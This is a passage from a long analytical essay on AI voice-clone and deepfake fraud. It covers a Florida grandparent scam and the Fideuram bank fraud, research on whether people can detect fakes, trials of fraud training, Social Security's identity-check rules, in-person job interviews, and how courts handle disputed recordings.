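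The table sets out some checks that were open in each case. The times are rough estimates.

| Who could have checked | Check | Time | What discouraged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightwell or her grandson | Call or text the daughter | A minute or two, if she answered | The story about the confiscated phone |
| Brightwell | Ask the caller something only her daughter would know | Seconds | A man soon took over the call |
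| Brightwell | Ring the county jail to ask if her daughter was there | Perhaps 15 minutes | Fear of delaying her release |
| A bank cashier | Ask what the cash was for | Seconds | The warning to keep it secret |
| Molesini | Ring Messina on a number he already had | A few minutes | The message's urgency |
| Molesini | Ring Nastasi through the law firm's switchboard | A few minutes | Molesini thought he had just spoken to him |
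| The finance director | Ring a counterpart at Intesa | A few minutes | The order came from the chairman |

Even if Molesini's time is worth €1,000 an hour, a ten-minute call back to verify a €95 million request uses €167 of it and pays for itself when the chance of a fake is above roughly 1 in 540,000.

It isn't clear how long the bank had to catch the fraud. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the money disappeared within a few hours, while La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February. If La Stampa is right, the fraud spanned two nights, and anyone involved could have mentioned the deal to Intesa in that time.

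According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after money had left. A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Prosecutors in Milan, working with magistrates in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank, and a judge ordered the money seized. Reuters counts about €53 million as recovered and €36 million as missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. La Stampa puts the loss at €39.5 million.

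The transfers came from Fideuram's own treasury, so the loss falls on the bank and ultimately on Intesa's shareholders. Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. He is not under investigation, and according to il Giornale, the bank has taken no action against him.

### Was it really AI?

Nobody has published a recording or forensic analysis of either call. The claim that AI was used in the Brightwell case rests on what she and her daughter believe. Fox 13 noted that detectives had not publicly confirmed it, and the AI Incident Database calls the clone "purported". Brightwell suspects that the scammers took her daughter's voice from videos on social media, which is possible, but she has not identified a particular clip.

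The same script can work with a voice that doesn't match. In CBS News' *How con artists use AI, apps, social engineering to target parents, grandparents*, Susan Monahan, 81, describes a call from a frantic man posing as her grandson, who said he had hit a pregnant woman with his car. When she told him he didn't sound like himself, he said he had a cold. She lost thousands of dollars. Sobbing can hide a poor imitation as well as a cold can, so Brightwell's certainty is weaker evidence than it seems.

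AI seems more likely in the Fideuram case. Molesini knew the lawyer, and the call needed a calm voice talking business, which is harder for a stranger to fake than weeping. Il Post notes that recordings of prominent people are easy to find online in interviews, conferences and company videos. But the claim that AI was used comes from unnamed sources and an investigation that hasn't reached court.

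Neither scam depended on AI alone. Someone still had to write a plausible story and collect a box of cash or open accounts abroad. Before voice cloning became easy, criminals were already stealing millions from Italian companies by impersonation. Il Giornale lists €5.5 million taken from Sisal and €18 million from Maire Tecnimont, and treats the cloned voice as a step up from those frauds.

### What the bank's money bought

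Money does not guarantee safety from this kind of deception, even for a bank. Fideuram manages about €450 billion for its clients. Its parent's customer guide, Intesa Sanpaolo's *Digital Security*, warns that a call can't always be trusted even when it displays an Intesa number, and tells anyone with doubts to call their branch. In July 2025 Intesa Sanpaolo signed an agreement with the Carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces, to protect branch staff and prevent fraud against elderly and vulnerable people (Intesa Sanpaolo, 2025). Seven months later, the chairman of one of its own banks was a victim.

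Wealth made the fraud harder to spot in one respect. A cashier may well wonder why a retired customer suddenly wants $15,000 in cash, but Il Post notes that a request for nearly €100 million was normal for this type of transaction. Seniority also worked against the bank, because the finance director was well placed to make an independent check but the instruction came from the chairman. It's unclear from the press accounts whether Fideuram had no rule requiring a call back or the chairman's word overrode one.

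*Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (il Giornale, 2026) describes two more Milan investigations into cloned voices, besides the Fideuram case. A manager at one bank allegedly authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks recovered part of the money.

The bank's resources did give it a good chance of getting money back. Fideuram could alert banks in several countries, hire a lawyer to file a complaint and have prosecutors pursue the funds across borders, whereas Brightwell had only an online appeal. Fideuram recovered about 56% of what it had sent.

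Wealthy people can also pay someone else to do the checking. In 2025 scammers using a voice like that of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, called some of the country's richest business people. Lucia Aleotti, whose family runs the drug company Menarini, credited an attentive personal assistant with spotting the attempt, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million and later got it back. Another report in the database says that many targets were immediately suspicious, and that the scammers falsely promised one who paid €1 million that the Bank of Italy would reimburse him. The false guarantee exploited moral hazard by giving the target less reason to be careful.

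These stories show that an assistant or a finance director can protect an employer only if the employer lets them question requests. We can't tell from them how often rich people or banks fall for cloned voices, because foiled attempts rarely make the news.

### Can people hear the difference?

Brightwell and Molesini both believed the voices they heard, and experiments suggest that most people would do little better. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played volunteers real recordings and AI clones of the same speakers. Listeners thought that a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time. Asked whether a voice was AI-made, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

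*Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) also reports how often people doubt real voices. Listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real recordings to be human. Someone who hung up on every voice that sounded artificial would therefore reject 42% of clones and 38% of genuine callers, so this check is almost worthless.

Fake speech from older software was easier to detect. *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin, and they spotted 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved their results only slightly.

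Synthetic faces are at least as hard to detect. In *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to tell real photographs from synthetic ones, and the participants were right 48% of the time. A separate group of 219, who learned what flaws to look for and got feedback after every answer, were right 59% of the time. A third group of 223 rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

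In *Fooled Twice*, Köbis and colleagues (2021) showed 210 people deepfake and genuine videos. Participants tended to judge the videos authentic and overestimated their own ability to detect deepfakes. Neither telling them why detection mattered nor paying them for correct answers made them more accurate.

Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*. Their averages by medium are:

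| Medium | Average accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 62 | 38–83 |
| Video | 57 | 48–67 |
| Images | 53 | 42–65 |
| Text | 52 | 37–66 |
| All | 56 | 49–62 |

Every interval includes 50%, so the pooled results don't rule out guessing in any medium. Software has improved since most of these experiments, so the averages are more likely to overstate than understate how well people do today.

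Age makes some difference to how well people detect fakes. Older participants did worse in *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke et al., 2024), which tested 1,276 people on images, sound and video, and in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller et al., 2022), which tested 472 players on sound in an online game. Native speakers did better than non-native speakers, which matters for immigrants taking calls in a second language. There is less evidence on education, but expertise seems to help little. IT professionals did no better than other players in Müller's game, and people who knew more about synthetic media were not significantly more accurate in Cooke's study.

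None of these experiments reproduces Brightwell's situation. The volunteers listen calmly to strangers' voices, knowing that some of the clips are fake. Brightwell knows her daughter's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, which ought to help her. But the voice she heard was crying over a phone line, and she had no reason to expect a fake. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

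### The case for teaching people to protect themselves

If people can't detect a fake by listening or looking, the best advice is to use checks that don't depend on either. One is calling back on a known number. Another is a code word agreed in advance within a family, which Brightwell's family now recommends. A code word is especially useful against the story she heard because it can be checked during the call, even if the police have supposedly taken the phone. It would also have worked for Molesini and Messina.

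These habits cost almost nothing and need no new law, no detector and no cooperation from the company whose software made the voice. They also stop impostors who use no AI, such as a caller posing as a grandson with a cold. Often only the family can make the check, because neither a bank nor a phone company knows what question to ask the daughter. The FTC's 2026 "Never Ever" campaign also tries to teach people to protect themselves.

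The case for a code word is closer than it looks, though. Americans reported losing $5 million to cloned relatives in fake emergencies in 2025, or about two cents per adult. Agreeing on a code word might take each person five minutes, worth $1.25 at $15 an hour, which equals about 67 years of reported losses per adult. But if true losses were sixteen times as high, as in the FTC's upper estimate for all fraud, a code word that always worked would recover that $1.25 in about four years. Counting ordinary impostor calls and the much greater harm of losing one's savings would shorten that time further, so a code word meets Herley's standard.

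Getting people to use the advice at the right moment is harder. Intesa's guide tells customers to call their branch if they have any doubts, but a good clone leaves no doubts, so the advice fails against the fakes it is most needed for. The rule has to depend on the request, so that anyone who urgently asks for money gets a call back, even a daughter whose voice the listener is certain they recognize. People may find that hard to do when the caller sounds like their crying child. A code word can also be hard to use in an emergency, since someone who has really been in a crash may forget it.

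### What trials of training have found

Before Brightwell received the call, the Florida Attorney General's Office had warned about AI voice scams that imitate family members. The alert was part of its *Summer Scams Series* and came out under Ashley Moody, who left the post in January 2025. It is unclear whether Brightwell saw the alert.

The most relevant trial is *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), in which Scheibe and colleagues warned past fraud victims about one of two scams. Two or four weeks later, an assistant with telemarketing experience phoned them all with a mock version of one of those scams. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright. People who had been warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse flatly, but that warning lost its effect over time, while the warning about the other scam did not. This is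 encouraging for campaigns like "Never Ever", though a sales pitch is much less frightening than a call claiming that a daughter is in jail.

Burke and colleagues (2022), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, found that short online lessons also made people less willing to invest in fraudulent offers. The benefit lasted longer when people received a reminder.

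The workplace evidence is much less favourable. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised experiment that sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Employees who clicked on a link got either training or an error page. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

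One reason is that people barely looked at the lessons. In more than three quarters of cases they spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Under 2% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

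*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2022) reports a similar result from a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Training that appeared after a click did not make people more resilient and seems to have made some more likely to click again, perhaps because they came to feel the company was protecting them.

These trials don't settle whether calling back works, because phishing training mostly teaches people to inspect a message for flaws, the skill that AI makes least useful. Nobody seems to have run a proper trial of family code words, or of a rule to call back whenever someone asks for money. The hospital study does show that people give little attention to lessons they didn't ask for, which would be a problem for any campaign.

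An organisation can get around this problem by making the check compulsory. The accountant Gallup interviewed didn't need to remember any advice at work, because a colleague had to phone the recipient before a wire transfer went out. A rule like that would have added a few minutes to each large payment at Fideuram, but it would have had to apply to the chairman too.

Lain and colleagues also found that warnings on suspicious emails reduced clicks, and that employees' reports of such emails gave the company a quick and practical way to spot new attacks. A few alert people could therefore protect thousands of colleagues. But a call in a daughter's cloned voice reaches only one household, so nobody else can receive it first and raise the alarm. The next person who could notice the fraud is the cashier handling the withdrawal.

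## Having to appear in person: Social Security claims and job interviews

Unlike a cashier, a benefits office that works by telephone can't see the person it is dealing with. It has a problem like Brightwell's, because a stranger can call, claim to be a particular person and ask for money to be sent somewhere new. The simplest remedy is to make people come in. That stops a thief abroad, however good the thief's software is, but it also makes honest claimants travel to an office.

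The biggest recent American dispute over having to appear in person involved the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 70 million people. Until April 2025, someone who wanted the money sent to a different bank account could call and answer questions about details in the agency's records. In *What to Know about Proving Your Identity* (2025), the agency explained that criminals now get past such questions with stolen personal information, often bought on the dark web. The dispute wasn't about AI, which the agency didn't list among its reasons, but voice clones have made inexpensive remote checks fail at other institutions too.

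### What the agency proposed, withdrew and kept

The agency announced the new rules in March 2025 and then revised them several times. Its press releases *Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) and *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) describe the first two versions, and NBC San Diego reported the third.

| Announced | Rule | What became of it |
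| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 March 2025 | Change bank details online or at an office, never by phone alone | In force for two weeks from 14 April |
| 18 March | The same for all benefit claims | Never took effect |
| 26 March | Disability, Medicare and low-income (SSI) claims exempt; retirement, survivors' and family claims still covered | Withdrawn before it began |
| 9 April | All claims allowed by phone, but claimants flagged as suspicious must visit an office | Dropped by July |
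| April | Bank details can change by phone if the caller supplies a one-time PIN | Still in force |
| 18 July | PIN needed for four more phone services, such as changing an address | Withdrawn on 31 July |

The rule therefore covers only changes of bank details, as the agency confirmed in a March 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). To get the PIN, a caller signs in to an online Social Security account and reads an eight-digit code to a staff member. Opening an account requires uploading a photo ID and a selfie to Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, or to ID.me, a private company. Callers who can't do this can ask their bank to make the change or visit an office. In cases of "dire need", a manager can let them answer the old questions instead.

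Even the agency's staff have been confused about whether the PIN is compulsory. The agency described it as voluntary in a filing on 31 July 2025, *mySocial Security* (2025). Government Executive (2025) reported in August that staff instructions still required it for changes made by phone, and AARP, which represents older Americans, also describes it as mandatory for those changes. "Voluntary" seems to mean that people can make the changes another way.

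The Social Security Administration expected half of callers to fail its new verification requirement, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices*. The agency's 2026 notice estimates that 528,626 people a year will complete the change with a PIN, while 2,084,532, or nearly 80% of the total, will drop out and use another method. The cost estimate in its *Supporting Statement for my Social Security* assumes that everyone who drops out will visit an office. Some will presumably go online or to their bank instead, so the number of extra visits is uncertain.

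### How much fraud there was

On 12 March 2025, in *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services*, the Social Security Administration said that about 40% of its direct deposit fraud (stealing a benefit by redirecting it to another account) involved a phone call. An engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, misstated this figure on television as the share of calls to change bank details that came from fraudsters. Elon Musk and Vice President J.D. Vance repeated versions of the claim, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025).

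The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the restrictions, replied that fraudsters had redirected the payments of less than 0.01% of beneficiaries in 2023. That is a poor measure too, because most beneficiaries don't change banks in a given year. A useful measure would be the share of account changes that are thefts.

*Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, estimated that unauthorised changes made through the national phone line in the last three months of 2023 had misdirected the benefits of about 1,197 people. They lost $2.2 million, or about $1,850 each, and by April 2025 the agency had not recovered about $2 million of it. Staff on the line made about 75,000 changes in October 2024. If they made changes at the same rate in late 2023, roughly one change in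 190 was a theft, and the average loss across all changes was about $10.

The audit also contains the best case for stricter checks. One thief changed a Nebraska woman's address as well as her bank account, so the letter that should have warned her went to North Carolina. A retired man lost a $1,343 payment in November 2023. The agency put an alert on his record, but someone redirected his money again the following May. The agency normally replaces stolen benefits, and these two people waited one to two weeks each time. But of the 82 victims in the auditors' sample, 19 (two of whom had died) still had no replacement payment in April 2025, well over a year after the thefts began. For someone who lives on that payment, one trip to an office might be much less harmful than losing it.

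It's less clear that the old questions failed. The auditors listened to 225 calls from October 2024 and found that staff had not checked the caller properly in 77 of them, though none of the 77 had led to a known theft. They had no recordings for the 2023 thefts because the agency then kept calls for only 60 days. So nobody knows whether the thieves had the right answers or staff never asked for them. If staff skipped the questions, better supervision would have stopped some of the thefts without requiring anyone to appear in person.

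In April 2025, the Social Security Administration began screening new benefit claims made by phone. It found two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims, according to an internal document that Nextgov/FCW obtained and Government Executive reported on. The screening flagged fewer than 1% of claims, or at most about 550 for each probable fraud. It also added a three-day hold and slowed retirement claims by 25%.

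Leland Dudek, a former acting head of the agency, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days, counting phone and internet transactions that involved bank details. Biometric Update's *Social Security Admin eases phone ID verification rules, but confusion persists* instead reports 20,000 suspicious calls and says that most of the callers never called back. Those callers may have been thieves deterred by a stricter check or pensioners who gave up.

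### Who has to travel, and what a trip costs

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Social Security Service Restrictions Burden Seniors With Long, Unnecessary Travel* cites the Social Security Administration's figure of 1.93 million extra office visits a year. Half of Americans aged 65 and over must drive at least 33 minutes round trip to an office, and 13.5 million must drive more than an hour, assuming no traffic. More than 6 million don't drive, and nearly 8 million have a disability or medical condition that makes leaving home difficult.

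The withdrawn plans would have sent many more people to Social Security offices. *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits* cites an agency estimate of 75,000 to 85,000 extra visitors a week if claimants had been required to prove their identity in person. People cannot apply for survivors' benefits online, so newly widowed people would have had to visit an office. The July plan would have added 3.4 million visits a year, according to AARP.

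People in rural areas travel furthest. In North Dakota, 13,000 older people live a round trip of more than 180 miles from their nearest office. Alaska has three offices, and some of its communities have no road to any of them. An estimated 60,000 Alaska residents lack broadband, so many of the people with the longest journeys also cannot get a PIN at home.

Suppose a retired woman lives 30 miles by road from the office. The agency values people's time at $23.47 an hour, and reports an average wait of 23 minutes at an office and nine minutes to make the change. The other figures are assumptions: a 40-minute drive each way, 15 cents a mile for petrol, a taxi at $2.50 a mile, and a $5 bus that takes 75 minutes each way, with a 15-minute walk between her home and the stop and an hour's wait for the bus back.

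| How she changes her bank details | Time | Cash | Value of time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By phone, with a PIN | 11 minutes | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| Driving herself | 1 h 52 min | $9 | $44 | $53 |
| By taxi | 1 h 52 min | $150 | $44 | $194 |
| By bus | 4 h 32 min | $10 | $106 | $116 |

If she has no car, the trip costs her at least 27 times as much as the phone call, and she may live somewhere with no bus. The taxi fare alone would be 11% of a monthly benefit like the one stolen from the retired man. If she arrives without an accepted identity document and has no online account, the staff book her a second appointment and she pays for the trip again.

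Thefts average $10 per change, so by the reasoning in the first section, the check is worth at most $10 each time. The PIN is worthwhile if it stops about half the thefts. An office visit isn't worthwhile even for the typical older driver, whose 33 minutes on the road and 32 minutes in the office are worth about $25. Visits would be worthwhile only if more than one change in 73 were otherwise a theft. Dudek's figure could support that rate. About 220,000 people a month ask to change their details by phone, so the visits would break even if 15% of the 20,000 suspicious attempts were phone thefts that would have succeeded. The agency hasn't published the actual share.

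Public funds usually cover stolen benefits in the end, so in-person checks mainly save public money, but claimants have to make the trip. The agency estimates that the PIN procedure costs the public $28.5 million in time, a figure that leaves out travel, which it counts in a separate filing. Some people faced with such a trip don't claim at all. Research published by the American Economic Association found that disability benefit receipt fell by 16% in areas near Social Security offices that had closed, according to Moneywise.

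### Job interviews

Some employers have brought back in-person job interviews because of AI. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, named Google, Cisco and McKinsey. According to Shibu's *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (2025), Google requires at least one in-person round, and McKinsey asks its hiring managers to arrange at least one in-person meeting.

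Recruiters worry mostly about cheating. They told the Journal that candidates in video interviews were reading out answers from AI. Deepfake applicants, who use AI to pass as someone else and then steal data or money once hired, are rarer but more dangerous, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial intelligence is pushing companies to return to in-person interviews* (2025). Recruiters' impressions are not a reliable measure of how common either problem is, and recruiters may mistake a nervous candidate reading from notes for one reading from a chatbot.

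In-person interviews work well against hidden prompts, but they stop impostors only if someone later checks that the person who starts work is the person who was interviewed. They can also protect candidates, because scammers impersonate employers too. A company website and LinkedIn page misled a freelancer Gallup interviewed, and meeting her supposed client at its real office would have given her better evidence.

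US law doesn't generally require employers to pay for interview travel. Large firms often do so for professional jobs, but refunding the fare doesn't replace lost wages. If interviews that require travel spread to lower-paid work, a shift worker earning $15 an hour might lose $120 in wages and pay $40 for a coach ticket. If each of four finalists had an equal chance, that would average $640 for each job won, or $480 if the employer refunded the ticket. A salaried applicant could take a day of paid leave instead. Carers and disabled applicants may not be able to travel at all, and an employer who sees only that they declined the interview won't know why.

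One advantage of the employers' approach over the Social Security plan of March 2025 is that a single in-person round can come late in the process. If an employer interviews 100 applicants by video and invites four to the office, only those four have to travel, rather than all 100 for an in-person first round.

### Who else could make the journey

The Social Security Administration already has one inexpensive way to spare beneficiaries the trip. A bank that has checked a customer's identity can send the new account details directly to the agency. Not every bank offers this, and it isn't open to people with a fraud block on their record, which stops changes through banks and online. Beneficiaries can ask for a block as a precaution, but the agency also adds one after a theft, so some victims have to appear in person.

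Identity checks could also take place at post offices, which far outnumber Social Security offices. Login.gov already lets people who can't prove their identity online do so at participating post offices. That shortens the trip, but applicants still need an accepted document and have to set up an online account.

The agency can also travel to the claimant. It has sent mobile teams to remote parts of Alaska, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026), and planned to let Alaskans request replacement Social Security cards online, which 15,000 of them need each year. Home visits may be fairly inexpensive. At the $34.28 an hour the agency assumes for its staff, driving to the woman 30 miles away, making the change and driving back would cost about $60 including petrol, roughly half the cost of her bus trip. Visiting five people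 in the same town on the same day would cost about $16 each. Overheads would add to this, and the agency paying for the visits had, by the center's account, cut 7,000 staff.

Paying claimants' fares would be simpler, and the agency would bear the cost of each visit it requires. Officials who had to pay $150 for a taxi would have more reason to ask whether the visit was needed. Employers could likewise pay for job candidates' tickets and lost wages, which would give them the same reason to question in-person interviews.

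Free digital identity accounts could remove most in-person trips. Once someone has proved who they are, they can use the same account for later changes, and each check takes only a few minutes. But the American systems have had trouble earning trust. Biometric Update reports that critics accused the agency that runs Login.gov of misleading other departments about whether it met a federal standard for identity checks, and that the IRS faced a backlash in 2022 for making taxpayers use ID.me's face recognition. Generative AI can also imitate uploaded selfies and documents, so these services have to keep improving their checks.

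A free account doesn't help someone who has no smartphone, no broadband or no current photo ID. The dire-need exception covers some of these people, but only if they know to ask and a manager agrees. The agency then verifies their identity with the questions it had stopped trusting.

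## Disputed recordings in court

Courts also make people appear in person to vouch for recordings. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a video, photograph or sound recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from one witness who was present at the recorded event, or who knows the speaker's voice, is usually enough. The jury then decides whether to believe the recording. Most states have similar rules.

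A good voice clone could pass this test easily. Sharon Brightwell could have testified in good faith that the voice on the phone was her daughter's. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement in Virginia, the defendant said a recorded call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness recognised the defendant's voice, according to the May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. The recording may well be genuine, but the witness's testimony does little to rule out a clone.

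### A fake the judge could see

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial. They were representing themselves, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Their evidence included two videos of a witness, Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared these with a third video that seemed to show the real Haas. The speaker in the first two had a different accent, showed little expression and moved her mouth out of time with the words.

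Other details counted against the plaintiffs. At a hearing in June 2025, one of them said that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she couldn't reach them, according to the legal-technology group EDRM. One video's metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file) listed an iPhone 6 Plus as its source. The plaintiffs' explanation depended on Apple's AI features, but the judge said these need at least an iPhone 15 Pro, as quoted in eDiscovery Today (2025). Kolakowski dismissed the whole case in September and refused to reconsider in November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

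Kolakowski could do this because the fakes were poor. Daniel Capra, the law professor who writes the committee's drafts, thought they were among the worst ever made. Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them.

### When a challenge needs an expert

Most judges say they wouldn't require an expert before looking into a claim that a recording is a deepfake. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, asked federal judges what a party would have to show first. Of the 679 who had never faced such a claim and described what they would want, 42% would accept some minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% wanted an expert.

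A party who disputes a recording needs an expert when the other side has one. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man sued a Las Vegas casino after a scuffle with its security staff and claimed that someone had added words he never spoke to the footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The casino's owner filed a report from a forensic analyst who called the files authentic, and the police swore that their own footage was unaltered. The plaintiff had no expert. The judge also watched the footage, saw no sign of alteration and ruled that the plaintiff's personal belief wasn't enough.

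Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose *Forbes* article appears in the committee's papers, recommends examining the phone or computer that made the recording as well as the clip itself. A genuine photograph sits among thousands of others with matching file names, timestamps and system records, while a forged text message may have no matching entry in the phone's message database. Daniel does this work for a living and has an interest in recommending it, but the logic is the same as for calling back on a known number. The device often belongs to the other party, so the challenger may need a court order as well as an expert.

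New York's highest court may have moved this cost to the party offering the video. *Matter of M.S.* (2026) concerned videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated them. The videos showed the real room and its furniture, but the majority reasoned that forgers can build fakes from genuine footage, and it also pointed to the technical skills of someone who had held the videos. The dissenting judges said that anyone could now allege a deepfake without evidence and force the other side to hire an expert.

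### Who can pay

Forensic analysis can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (Delfino, 2025). The help people can get depends on the kind of case.

- **Federal criminal defendants.** Public defender offices pay experts from their own budgets. Under the Criminal Justice Act, a private lawyer appointed for someone who can't afford one can ask the judge to fund an expert. The act caps the fee at $2,400, adjusted for inflation, unless the judge certifies that the work is unusual and the chief judge of the circuit approves more.
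- **State criminal defendants.** In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court gave poor defendants a right to a psychiatrist when their sanity is a serious issue. Lower courts have disagreed about how far this extends to other experts.
- **Legal aid clients.** Delfino found no government programme that subsidises forensic experts in civil cases, and legal aid organisations may lack the money and technical knowledge to help.
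- **People without lawyers.** They face the same fee, and they also have to find the expert and work out what to ask.

A party that pays for forensic tests on a disputed recording usually can't recover the money by winning. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own costs, and a 1987 Supreme Court ruling limits what a winner can recover for an expert witness to travel and an attendance fee, now $40 a day, unless Congress has authorised more. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings generally don't pay for the tests.

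Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for $4,000 and plays a fake voicemail in which the tenant admits owing it. The tenant has, say, a 30% chance of winning without an expert and a 90% chance with one. The expert therefore saves the tenant 0.6 × $4,000 = $2,400 on average, but even a fairly cheap one might charge $10,000. Hiring one is worthwhile only if the dispute is over more than about $16,700. Without an expert, the tenant would lose an average of $2,800 at trial, so it is better to settle for anything up to that amount, despite owing nothing. In a $5 million case, hiring the same expert is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points.

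A criminal defendant may need an expert to stay out of prison. In 2021 prosecutors accused Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania mother, of making deepfakes to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. She denied it. Delfino writes that Spone couldn't afford a forensic examination, but that press attention led a private firm to do one for free. Prosecutors later admitted that they couldn't prove the videos were fake.

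### The liar's dividend

In 2018 the driver of a Tesla Model X died when it hit a concrete barrier on a California highway. The driver's family sued the company in *Huang v. Tesla* and wanted to question its chief executive, Elon Musk, under oath. The Star's *Elon, or deepfake?* (2023) quotes a 2016 statement the family attributed to Musk, that two Tesla models could already "drive autonomously with greater safety than a person". In a filing quoted by Boing Boing (2023), Tesla said it could neither admit nor deny that the recordings of Musk were genuine because he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes.

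Judge Evette Pennypacker found this "deeply troubling". According to Above the Law (2023), she wrote that famous people could say whatever they liked and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours, and Fortune (2023) reports that at the hearing the next day she saw no other way forward. The order gave the job of checking the clips to Musk, who could do it most easily because he could watch them and say whether he remembered the events. The parties settled on the eve of trial.

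The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this kind of gain the liar's dividend. As people learn how good deepfakes are, liars can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This tactic worked against written reports but largely failed when participants had seen video.

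That is reassuring for courts, where jurors usually see the recording itself. But the participants were judging politicians, and AI video has improved greatly since the experiments. An earlier British experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More of them were left uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so uncertainty about a recording may be enough for an acquittal.

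Judges have several ways to stop a baseless claim that a recording is fake. Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that they can exclude general evidence about how easy fakes are to make, and that a federal court in New York overturned a judgment after the winning side's lawyer called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis. In civil cases, one party can also ask the other to admit that a recording is genuine. If the other party refuses without good reason, the judge can make it pay the reasonable cost of proving it. That could help someone with a genuine recording, but only if they can pay for the proof first.

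Unsupported claims that a recording is fake have mostly failed so far. An Iowa appeals court rejected one in a sexual abuse case in 2026, and a jury convicted Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, after his lawyer raised another. Canadian judges are taking a similar approach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario court that accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims about police footage. Requiring evidence stops liars, but it also stops honest people who can't afford to get it, such as the tenant with the forged voicemail, who looks to a judge much like someone bluffing.

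### Two draft rules

The committee has drafted two new rules. Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI and that no expert presents, such as a program's opinion that two artworks are similar. Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes.

| Rule | What the party offering the item must show | What a challenger must show | Who probably needs the expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 901 today | Enough for a reasonable juror to accept it | Nothing by rule, but doubts need support to persuade anyone | The challenger |
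| *Matter of M.S.*, as the dissent reads it | That the video is not a deepfake | Perhaps only a suspicion | The party offering it |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | After a successful challenge, that the item is more likely than not authentic | First, enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | The challenger if the signs are subtle, then the party offering it |
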